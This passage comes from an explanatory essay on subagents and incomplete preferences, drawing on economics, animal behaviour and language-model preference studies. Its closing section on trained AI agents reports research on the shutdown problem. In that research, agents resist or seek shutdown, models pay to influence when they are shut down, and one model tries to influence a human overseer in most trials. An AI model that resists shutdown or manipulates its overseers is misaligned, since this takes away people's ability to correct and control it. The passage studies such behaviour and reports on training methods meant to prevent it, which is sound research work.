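| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.558 |
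| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.552 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but this preference reverses when each option carries the same chance of ending up in California instead. Their preferences are complete and transitive, yet no expected-utility maximiser could have them. Subagents could therefore complete their joint preferences without becoming the expected-utility maximiser that Wentworth and Lorell predict.

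Garrabrant argues that the couple would refuse if someone tried to exploit them by waiting until the job fell through and then charging them a cent to change their destination from Atlanta to Boston. They chose their plan as a fair division across both possibilities, and they stick to it after learning which one is real.

*On The Independence Axiom* makes the same point using a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and its choices depend only on what is still possible. The second condition is close to the separability principle in Gustafsson's money pumps. An agent that drops this condition can violate independence and still follow its plans, so the trader can't charge it for changing them. A couple who can't stick to a plan could instead predict that they will choose Boston and plan for that.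 They would avoid paying for a change of mind, but end up with a plan they consider slightly worse.

Some of Garrabrant's readers objected that the couple's taste for fairness belonged in an ordinary utility function, which would restore independence. Others found it odd that people should rank two real cities differently because of a job that no longer exists. Enforcement is also a problem. Once the job is gone, Bob is asked to live in Atlanta in return for a benefit he never received, and he may well want to renegotiate.

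### Coalitions as procedures

In 2025, Ngo argued that a coalition should be an incentive-compatible decision procedure, meaning one that its members have reason to follow honestly. He contrasted this with Harsanyi's weighted sum, using the example of a cake that Alice and Bob each value in proportion to how much they get. A weighted sum would give the whole cake to one of them, unless it was indifferent to how the cake was divided, in which case a tiny bribe could decide the outcome. They could toss a coin for the cake, but the loser would want to back out. Each would also have a reason to lie about their utilities when setting the weights.

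If Alice cuts and Bob chooses, neither has to trust the other. Alice can guarantee herself half by cutting equally, and Bob can guarantee himself half by taking the piece he prefers.

The rule doesn't always reward a fair cut, however. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, and Bob likes chocolate three times as much as vanilla, while Alice likes both equally. If Alice knows this, she can cut off slightly more than two-thirds of the chocolate half. Bob will take that piece because it is worth just over half the cake to him, and Alice keeps almost two-thirds of the cake.

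Ngo lists other simple procedures. Each subagent might control one kind of decision, or they might vote, or one might choose which other subagent to put in charge. For choosing between values he favours a random ballot, which picks a voter by lot and adopts that voter's favourite. No voter gains by lying about its favourite, but voters can gain by agreeing on a compromise. Suppose again that each pizza subagent values a whole pizza with its topping at 30 and half a pizza at 20. A random ballot gives each an expected 15, so both would gain if they both voted for half and half. Neither would switch alone, because its expected utility would fall to 10. Ngo acknowledges that such bargaining also encourages subagents to begin with extreme demands.

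*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a later formal model of when subagents gain by combining. Each subagent has a probability distribution over outcomes. The combined distribution is found by raising each of these to the power of its subagent's weight, multiplying them together and rescaling the result. The paper proves that every subagent can be strictly better off in the combination. In a version where the outcomes are three toppings arranged in a circle, each subagent is nearly certain of a different topping but most wants the next one. The combined distribution gives every topping a probability of 1/3, so each subagent's favourite becomes much more likely. The subagents start with expectations almost opposite to their wishes, so the proof shows only that everyone can gain, not that they usually do.

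Several readers defended the weighted sum against Ngo. One pointed out that if Alice and Bob value cake in proportion to the amount, they should agree in advance to give it all to whichever of them turns out to be cheaper to supply. If each is equally likely to be cheaper, both can expect more cake than from sharing. Ngo replied that each would then exaggerate the cost of their cake, and that the one who got none would want to leave. An outsider could also exploit the rule by selling cake cheaply on condition that Alice ate it.

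Another reader argued that merging agents should choose an outcome that can't be improved for one without harming the other. If they can use lotteries, every such outcome maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo answered that this assumes they can build any merged agent they like. For example, two spouses who make separate decisions will sometimes act inconsistently. They could avoid this by putting one in charge and asking that person to consider the other's interests, but the other couldn't enforce the request.

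AI systems might be able to do better than spouses. One reader described a procedure in which two systems jointly supervise the building of a successor and verify its code before handing over their resources. Ngo thought this would work only if the systems' goals were written out explicitly, and a neural network's goals are not. Even then, a system could change its goals before the merger. If it made itself furious at the prospect of getting no cake, it could honestly demand a larger share. The reader suggested using records of each system's training to identify its original goals, but Ngo doubted that one system could reliably discover the goals of an equally intelligent system that was trying to hide them.

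## Observed choices of people, groups and animals

According to the bargaining arguments, subagents that can make binding agreements will obtain every gain they could share. This prediction is hard to check inside a single mind, because nobody can yet list its subagents. Households and ant colonies are easier to study, since a researcher can count the members and observe each one alone.

### Couples and single people

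Economists traditionally treated a household as one consumer with one utility function. This assumption restricts how its purchases respond to prices. Let qᵢ be the amount of good i that the household buys, pⱼ the price of good j, and x its total spending. Suppose pⱼ rises slightly and the household receives just enough money to afford its old purchases. Its purchases of good i then change at the rate

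Sᵢⱼ = ∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ ∂qᵢ/∂x.

For a single utility maximiser, Sᵢⱼ equals Sⱼᵢ. If raising the price of coffee by a dollar per kilo makes a shopper buy 10 grams more tea, then raising the price of tea by a dollar per kilo makes the same shopper buy 10 grams more coffee. This symmetry corresponds to the round-trip condition in Wentworth's comparison with an electric field. Without it, no single utility function fits the purchases.

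Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out what replaces symmetry when two people with different tastes reach an efficient, or Pareto-optimal, agreement. Such a household maximises

μu₁ + (1 − μ)u₂,

where the weight μ measures the first person's power and may itself depend on prices. For example, a rise in the price of petrol might weaken the bargaining position of a partner who drives to work. If μ never changed, this would be an ordinary weighted sum and symmetry would hold. If μ changes, the response to prices has two parts:

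Sᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ + aᵢbⱼ.

The first part, Σᵢⱼ, is symmetric. In the second, bⱼ is the effect of good j's price on the balance of power, and aᵢ is the effect of a shift in power on purchases of good i. A couple can therefore depart from symmetry in only one pattern, because a shift in power changes their purchases in the same proportions across goods, whichever price causes it.

To turn this into a test, let mᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ − Sⱼᵢ. For a single consumer every mᵢⱼ is zero. For an efficient couple they can differ from zero, but any four goods must satisfy

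m₁₂m₃₄ − m₁₃m₂₄ + m₁₄m₂₃ = 0.

If the household buys only four goods, this equation holds automatically, because spending has to add up to the budget and only relative prices matter, so the test needs at least five goods. A third household member would add another term like aᵢbⱼ and allow a second pattern, so the restriction weakens with each added member.

Browning and Chiappori applied these tests to surveys of household spending in Canada. The data rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. The single-consumer model also implies that purchases depend on a household's total income and not on who earned it, and the data for couples rejected this too. The data did not reject any of the restrictions for an efficient couple.

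The results for people living alone make this a strong test, because they show that the single-consumer model doesn't fail for everybody. The evidence for efficiency is weaker, since a test on noisy data may not reject a false theory. The test also can't identify how couples reach their agreements, because any procedure with an efficient result, including Nash bargaining, would satisfy the restrictions.

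Households can also use resources inefficiently. Christopher Udry found that farming households in Burkina Faso used labour and other inputs less intensively on women's plots than on comparable plots farmed by men. Moving some of these inputs to the women's plots should have increased the total harvest, so husbands and wives were missing a gain they could have secured with a contract.

### Ant colonies

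Most of the theory about subagents is about whether consistent members will form a consistent group. Ants choosing a nest are a case where the group is more consistent than its members.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, compared how lone ants and whole colonies choose between two nests. Adding a decoy, a third nest worse than both, changed lone ants' preference between the original two but not colonies' preference. An earlier experiment, described in Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, tested 26 colonies. They split about equally between nests A and B, with or without decoys such as a nest that resembled B but had an even brighter interior.

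Colonies may avoid the error because their members don't need to compare nests. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a simple model that reproduces the colonies' choices. Each ant in the model either rejects a nest and keeps searching, or accepts it and recruits other ants to it.

Suppose 100 ants have standards spread evenly from 1 to 100, and each accepts any nest that meets its standard. A nest of quality 70 then gets 70 acceptances and a nest of quality 60 gets 60. A decoy of quality 30 gets 30 and doesn't change the other totals, so this rule, like a fixed weighted sum, never produces a reversal. But the ants' standards have to differ. If every ant had a standard of 50, both good nests would get 100 acceptances and the colony couldn't tell them apart. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective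 rationality*, report that workers of the ant *Myrmica kotokui* do differ in this way, and that their colonies prefer the better of two options.

Later experiments found another advantage for colonies. It makes sense to spend less time choosing between similar nests, because choosing the worse one matters less. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* reports that whole colonies did decide faster when the nests were more similar, whereas lone ants took longer to move. However, *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* cites an experiment in which colonies did better than individuals on a difficult perceptual task but worse on an easy one.

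These results are a reason not to infer the members' rankings from the group's. A colony can choose as if it had a stable ranking of nests even if many of its ants have visited only one nest.

### Students choosing a partner

In a single mind, the researcher has to guess what the subagents are. Kenneth May tried this in a study published in 1954. He asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

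| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

If each trait acts as a subagent with one vote, X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth. This is the same cycle as in the vote on anchovies, basil and capers. Seventeen students chose in this cycle, and none in the opposite one. Among the other 45 students, 21 ranked the partners by intelligence, 12 by looks and none by wealth. The remaining 12 had some other ranking.

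So majority voting among traits fits about a quarter of the students. The fact that all 17 cycles ran in the same direction seems to support it, but chance could produce this too. Taking all the students together, X beat Y by 39 to 23, Y beat Z by 57 to 5, and Z beat X by 33 to 29. If each student had made three independent random choices with these probabilities, the expected number of cycles in the predicted direction would be

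62 × (39/62) × (57/62) × (33/62) ≈ 19,

and fewer than one in the other direction. Asking each student the same questions several times would help to separate a stable cycle from inconsistent answers.

The 17 students might also have been indifferent between all three partners. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes a warning from Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak that a researcher can interpret every inconsistency as indifference, but would then probably find indifference everywhere. Charging a small amount for each swap could test that interpretation, although May couldn't do this because the partners were imaginary. An indifferent student would refuse to pay for any of the swaps, while one with cyclic preferences would pay for all three.

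### Hunger in starlings

Some apparent conflicts within an animal come from a change in its needs. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) studied how decoys affect the choices of starlings that pecked coloured keys for food. Researchers can describe the options to people, but animals have to learn by trying them, and a decoy that supplies more food during training leaves the animal less hungry.

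The starlings chose between a large reward and a quick one. Each had a corresponding decoy, and a pause of 60 seconds followed every reward:

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Food per second of delay | Food per second, including the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 seconds | 0.50 | 0.071 |
| Quick | 2 | 4 seconds | 0.50 | 0.031 |
| Large decoy | 5 | 20 seconds | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Quick decoy | 1 | 4 seconds | 0.25 | 0.016 |

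The two decoys look equally poor if we count only the delay, but the large one supplies four times as much food over a whole session. The researchers separated the effect of the decoy from the effect of the food in three tests:

- Ten birds never saw a decoy but received free food that matched what one of the decoys would have supplied. They preferred the large reward more strongly when they got less free food (p < 0.008).
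- Six birds trained with each decoy in turn. They tended to prefer the large reward more strongly with the quick decoy, which left them hungrier (p = 0.06).
- Six other birds did the same, but extra food made up the difference between the decoys. Their preferences didn't detectably change (p = 0.68).

In the second group, the birds chose the quick reward in a larger share of three-way choices after training with the large decoy than of two-way choices after training with the quick decoy. This looked irrational because adding an option should never increase another option's share. The effect disappeared when the researchers compared two-way and three-way choices after the same training, when the birds were equally hungry.

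The third test had six birds in a group, so it could have missed a small effect. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger may explain some well-known cases of inconsistency in animals, though they do not claim that it explains all of them. In one experiment, grey jays that had first collected about 25 raisins each, and so had smaller stores, took greater risks for a large reward than jays that had collected about 62.

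A starling would make the same choices if it had a single ranking that depended on hunger, just as the traveller's preference between Boston and New York depended on where the trip began. Someone who recorded only the menus and the choices could still explain the reversal with subagents, because there is always some game between subagents that produces the recorded choices.

### Hunger and thirst in mice

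Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, studied two needs that compete directly. They gave mice that were both hungry and thirsty hundreds of choices between water and salted liquid food. A smell signalled that both were available, and the mouse's first lick determined which one it got. The researchers considered three simple rules:

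- satisfy one need completely, then the other
- always serve the greater need, which leads to regular alternation once the two are about equal
- choose at random each time.

None of them fitted the data from 15 mice over 22 sessions. The mice instead chose food or water in long bouts and switched suddenly. When the two needs were about equal, a mouse repeated its previous choice more than 90% of the time, and that choice predicted the next one better than the needs did. Bout lengths fitted a constant switching probability of about 6% per choice, which gives an average bout of about 16 choices.

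The second rule most resembles the one that gave control to whichever pizza subagent lacked its topping. In the mice, however, a need that had control tended to keep it, even while the mouse was satisfying that need.

The researchers also used light to activate thirst-signaling neurons in mice that were hungry but not thirsty. Sometimes a mouse switched from food to water, and the water choices continued for at least 10 seconds after the light went off. In recordings from many brain regions, about a fifth of the neurons carried information about the mouse's next choice before the smell arrived.

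Their model resembles a ball that jiggles at random on a surface with two hollows, one for food and one for water. Hunger and thirst deepen the hollows, and the ball's position when the smell arrives determines the choice. The model predicts that a mouse is more likely to switch if it waits longer between choices, and the data matched this prediction.

The intervention is better evidence for parts inside the animal than any record of choices, because it can change thirst without changing hunger. But it doesn't show that these parts are subagents with their own rankings of outcomes. The thirst neurons might only signal a need to a single system that chooses between goals.

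The experiment does not show whether the mice are exploitable, because every reward was free. If a mouse would give up something to swap food for water during a water bout, and to swap water for food during a food bout, a trader could profit from the random switches.

### Gaps in people's preferences

Most choice experiments make people pick an option, which hides any preferential gaps. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let 639 people say they ranked one gamble above another, ranked the two exactly the same, or didn't know how they ranked them. The gambles depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise.

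A committee with vetoes could have a gap between these gambles for two reasons:

| Committee member | Value of $11 or $9 | Value of $2 or $14 |
|---|---|---|
| Values money in proportion; thinks the chance of a verb is 1/3 | 9.67 | 10.00 |
| Values money by its logarithm; thinks the chance is 1/3 | 2.26 | 1.99 |
| Values money in proportion; thinks the chance is 0.4 | 9.80 | 9.20 |

The first two members disagree because one is more cautious, and the first and third because they have different beliefs.

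In the experiment, 39% of people reported at least one gap, but only about 3% of all comparisons produced one. Tastes seemed to matter more than beliefs. Among people who were certain about the chance of a verb, 36% reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were uncertain. Telling people the exact probability of the event didn't reduce the share who reported gaps. When the researchers made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share rose to 76%.

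When the same people compared the gambles without the option of a tie or "don't know", they violated transitivity far more often, and gaps and ties could explain about a third of these violations. Between the two parts of the experiment, 95% of people reversed at least one strict preference. Nielsen and Rigotti attribute these reversals to gaps that people hadn't reported or didn't know they had. The reversals were most common in the comparisons where other people said they didn't know, which supports this interpretation, but people also make more mistakes on difficult questions. The share of people with gaps is between 39% and 98%, depending on how one treats the reversals.

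To give people a reason to answer honestly, the researchers used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, ignoring any "don't know", and paid according to what the estimate predicted for a new pair of gambles. Someone who misunderstood this might have tried to manipulate it. However, two quite different methods of estimation produced similar answers, and most of those who reported gaps later said they hadn't known which gamble they preferred.

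Other experiments also find preference gaps in only some people. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* examined participants whose choices between risky and ambiguous gambles didn't fit the standard model. About half of them behaved as if they had gaps, while about a third seemed to like choosing at random. The choices of the rest fitted both explanations. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), participants chose among riskless options and could select several at once. Models that assume stable preferences, including some that allow ties or gaps, explained the choices of nearly 60% of participants well.

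Gaps in preferences can sometimes be detected without asking people about them. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021) give each option a lower and an upper utility. A voter prefers one candidate to another only if the first's lower utility exceeds the second's upper utility. A voter who prefers neither may vote for either. A candidate's vote share is therefore only an upper limit on the share of voters who prefer that candidate.

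The order of names on the ballot can narrow this down, since it may affect votes but shouldn't affect preferences. Suppose there are only two candidates, A and B, and A gets 55% of the vote when listed first and 48% when listed second, in otherwise similar places. Then at most 48% of voters can prefer A and at most 45% can prefer B, so at least 7% must have no preference.

Beresteanu and Rigotti applied the method to two 2018 Ohio Supreme Court races in Lorain County, where the order of the candidates varied between precincts and the ballot didn't list their parties. The order had a small but noticeable effect on the estimates. More than 20% of the people who turned out didn't vote in these races, which might also reflect gaps.

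Their method treats exact ties as too rare to matter, so it doesn't separate gaps from indifference. A voter who ranked the candidates exactly equal might also pick the first name on the list. The totals also don't show why a voter has a gap. One voter may be torn between one candidate's experience and the other's opinions, as a committee with vetoes would be. Another may know nothing about either candidate, but both voters could vote the same way.

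## Trained AI agents

Researchers can try to train preferential gaps into an AI system, which they can't do with people. Elliott Thornley wants to use such a gap to solve the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable agent that lets people turn it off. He has also argued that agents with preferential gaps need not follow dominated strategies.

### Why a gap might help with shutdown

An agent that prefers to keep running has a reason to keep people from switching it off, while one that prefers to shut down has a reason to get them to do so, perhaps by misbehaving.

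Thornley explains in LessWrong comments, posted as EJT, that making the agent indifferent doesn't solve the problem. A useful agent prefers doing a job well to doing it badly, so if its preferences are complete and transitive, it can't rank shutdown equal to both. If it ranks shutdown equal to the bad job, it prefers the good job to shutdown and may resist being shut down. If it ranks shutdown equal to the good job, it prefers shutdown to the bad job and may try to get shut down. An agent with a gap in its preferences can prefer the good job to the bad one and still have no preference between shutdown and either.

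This is why Thornley cares whether gaps in an agent's preferences make it exploitable. In 2015 Nate Soares and others looked for a design that would accept shutdown and didn't find one. Thornley thinks they failed because they considered only complete preferences, believing that coherence arguments required completeness.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Two subagents with vetoes are enough to produce these preferences. Both rank trajectories of the same length by how well the job goes, but one puts every longer trajectory above every shorter one, and the other does the reverse.

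Outside a simple test, an agent can rarely choose when it will shut down, but it may be able to change the probabilities. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes the agent maximise expected utility while ignoring the probability of each length. If two options X and Y both leave the same lengths possible, it chooses X whenever

Σ u(X given length l) > Σ u(Y given length l),

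where the sums run over those lengths. For example, suppose an AI system is drafting a speech and can spend some effort on making a later shutdown more likely:

| Option | Shutdown after 60,000 steps | Shutdown after 110,000 steps | Expected score | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 | 13 |
| Influence the timing | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 | 11 |

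A system that maximised its expected score would influence the timing, whereas one that met Thornley's condition would compare 13 with 11 and not influence it.

### Training the gap

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) designed a reward scheme for this purpose and tested it on very simple agents. Each agent moves around a small grid and collects coins until it shuts down. One square contains a button that delays shutdown, which may give the agent time to reach a more valuable coin.

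The agent plays many rounds in the same grid. In round i, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen a trajectory of this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected in a trajectory of this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the longer one in the first two rounds. In round 3, it gets 0.9 times c/m if it chooses the longer one again and about 1.11 times c/m if it switches.

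The agent does best by using each length equally often. It has no memory of earlier rounds, so it can't alternate and has to choose at random. Within each length, it should still collect the best coins.

In these experiments, an agent counts as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. A committee with vetoes would instead keep what it had. An indifferent agent might also choose at random, but the division by m makes this lack of preference a gap rather than indifference. If the coin available in the longer trajectory becomes more valuable, m rises with it, so the best policy is still to choose each length half the time. An indifferent agent would switch to the longer trajectory.

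In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gap carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 other grids. They also trained two small language models to choose between short and long versions of tasks such as writing a policy memo, then tested them on 500 prompts about different tasks.

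Their neutrality score measures how evenly an agent divides its choices between lengths. With two lengths it is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. Their usefulness score is the share of the available value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The latest version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results, where the comparison is a network trained with ordinary rewards or a language model before the new training:

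| Agent | Neutrality, comparison | Neutrality, new training | Usefulness, comparison | Usefulness, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO network | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C network | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

A harder test used prompts like the one about the speech, in which the models could pay to make a later shutdown more likely. The training prompts had involved no probabilities. Training cut Qwen's average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, paying was the most likely choice on more than half the prompts for both models, and afterward it almost never was. A model that fully met Thornley's condition would never pay, but these would still do so about a quarter of the time.

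Llama also became reluctant to influence the timing when doing so would have improved its score at every length. Refusing then goes against a preference, so Llama may partly have learned to leave shutdown alone whatever the consequences. Qwen did better. It favoured influence when this improved the scores and was close to indifferent when it had no effect on them. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model tried to influence a human overseer 91% of the time before training and 47% of the time after.

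These tests do not address trammelling, since the models faced separate choices and didn't have to remember what they had turned down.

Because of this gap, an agent can score perfectly on both measures and still collect far less than an ordinary agent, as Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. If the shorter trajectory offers a coin worth 2 and the longer one a coin worth 100, the trained agent averages 51, whereas an ordinary agent collects 100. In the speech example, leaving the timing alone means losing half a point. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that agents of this kind can be useful in that sense too, but the experiments have not yet tested this.

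Thorstad also doubts that the gap is necessary, because an agent that cares about what people want would treat a request to shut down as evidence that continuing could be dangerous. Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where training has failed to produce such an agent.

### Cycles in language models' choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the preferences that language models acquire without any such training. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and estimated how often three outcomes formed a cycle. The rate fell as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest. Random answers would give 25%, because two of the eight possible results for three pairs are cycles.

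Preferences can contain many cycles even when the rate of cyclic triples is low. With 500 outcomes there are about 20.7 million possible triples, so a rate of 1% would leave roughly 207,000 cycles. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) similarly reports that full transitivity is harder for models to maintain as the number of items grows.

These tests don't detect preferential gaps either. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how confidently and consistently they did so. A model with a gap might choose at random, which would look like indifference, or follow a habit, which would look like decisiveness. The "completeness index" in Buchanan and Foster's *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures only how likely a model is to pick something on the menu. To find a gap, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and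 see whether the model still had no preference.

Newer measurements mostly confirm that a single ranking fits well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices, and the models passed checks for transitivity. But offering models outcomes they ranked highly had no reliable effect on how well they performed.

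In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between tasks and begin the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, preference cycles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67.

Some of the cycles came from the order in which the options were presented. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two work tasks by odds of about 257 to 1. If a model always picks the first option and the order is random, a quarter of all triples will form cycles. Without the models with strong order biases, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for work tasks, and the work-task correlation could easily be chance.

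The order in which options are listed is a hidden state, like the origin of the traveller choosing between New York and Boston. But a trader can choose this order, and could sell such a model one swap after another by always listing the new item first. Wang and colleagues therefore count these cycles as incoherence, whatever their cause.

### One ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) challenge the idea that the remaining inconsistencies are just noise around one ranking. They gave seven models of up to 35 billion parameters repeated choices about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes.

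If each option has a fixed value plus independent random noise, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. A model that chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 70% of the time would break this rule without having a cycle. Nearly all the models broke it more than noise could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. Some also had cycles. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

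In Chawla and colleagues' alternative, a model draws one of several rankings at random each time it answers. This can produce the same cycle as majority voting. If the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are equally likely, the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. But a single ranking determines each answer, as in a random dictatorship, rather than a vote.

The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did, especially for moral dilemmas and half-lives. The effective number of rankings for moral dilemmas ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The higher figure is less certain because the method allowed at most five rankings and was less accurate at five in tests on artificial data. For jokes, Gemma 4 31B's effective number was about three.

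These rankings need not belong to subagents that want different things. DeepSeek-R1 14B also needed about three rankings for city populations, which have a correct order. Two of them put Denver third among 50 US cities and another put it 41st. This disagreement seems to come from confusion about Denver, and similar confusion could affect the model's moral choices. Chawla and colleagues say their results do not imply any mechanism inside the models.

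A low cycle rate is weak evidence that a model has no subagents. A weighted sum of many subagents' utilities never produces a cycle, and neither does majority voting among an odd number of subagents whose preferences all lie along one scale, such as left to right. Even a committee with vetoes could pass these tests by using a fixed ranking to answer whenever its members disagreed. A low rate is evidence against shifting control or majority voting among subagents with very different preferences, at least for the outcomes tested.

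### Pooling probabilities

A language model produces probabilities, so its subagents might combine probabilities instead of voting on pairs. Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo study this idea in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. In their main theorems, each subagent i values an outcome o at the logarithm of Pᵢ(o), the probability it assigns to that outcome. It benefits from joining a group with the combined distribution P if

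Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) > Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o),

where the sums run over all outcomes o. The right-hand side is what it would expect if it had sole control.

The reason for this measure is that training rewards a language model for giving high probability to the text it sees. Oddly, it implies that a subagent most wants whatever it considers most likely, so one that expects rain can't prefer sunshine.

The pizza subagents show the difference between two ways of combining probabilities. Suppose both consider a pizza with both toppings by far the most likely:

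| Outcome | Pepperoni subagent | Mushroom subagent | Average | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both toppings | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.918 |
| Pepperoni | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.041 |
| Mushroom | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.041 |
| Value to each subagent | −0.375 alone | −0.375 alone | −0.417 | −0.360 |

With equal weights, we multiply the two subagents' probabilities for each outcome and take the square root. This gives 0.90, 0.04 and 0.04, which we divide by their total, 0.98. Both subagents benefit, because this moves probability away from outcomes that either considers very unlikely and towards the one they both favour.

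Averaging makes both subagents worse off. It is equivalent to drawing a subagent at random and letting it decide alone, as in Chawla and colleagues' mixture. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that averaging can never benefit every member:

1. No distribution predicts outcomes drawn from P better than P itself does, so no member can value the average more highly than the average values itself.
2. An average of different distributions is more spread out than its members typically are, so it values itself less than the members, on average, value having sole control.
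3. The members' weighted total therefore falls, and at least one of them loses.

Ngo's earlier work on coalitional agency favoured a random ballot for choosing between values, which works like averaging. The theorem compares the ballot with sole control, which the subagents can't all have, so it doesn't show that a random ballot is a bad compromise.

With only two outcomes, multiplying the subagents' probabilities can't benefit everyone either. A subagent gains only if the outcome it considers more likely becomes more probable, and the combined probability always lies between the subagents' own. If two subagents give pepperoni probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the first gains and the second loses. If they give it 0.3 and 0.9, both lose. With three or more outcomes, every subagent can benefit in some groups, but in others this is impossible whatever weights they use.

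Multiplication fits the way most language models work. The last layer gives each possible next word a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Adding two weighted sets of scores before applying the formula is the same as multiplying the weighted probabilities. However, Lee, Kondor and Ngo also prove that any distribution without zeros can be split into any number of different subagents in this way, so we can't tell from the output alone which subagents a network contains, or whether it contains any.

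None of these studies has found such parts inside a network. Lee, Kondor and Ngo present their subagents as components of a probability model, which need not match any circuit in a trained network. Mazeika and colleagues report that language models represent utilities internally, but a single number for each outcome could come from one subagent or be the total from several. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for their rankings in models' written reasoning and internal activity. A stronger test would suppress the activity linked to one ranking and check whether the model's choices then follow the others.
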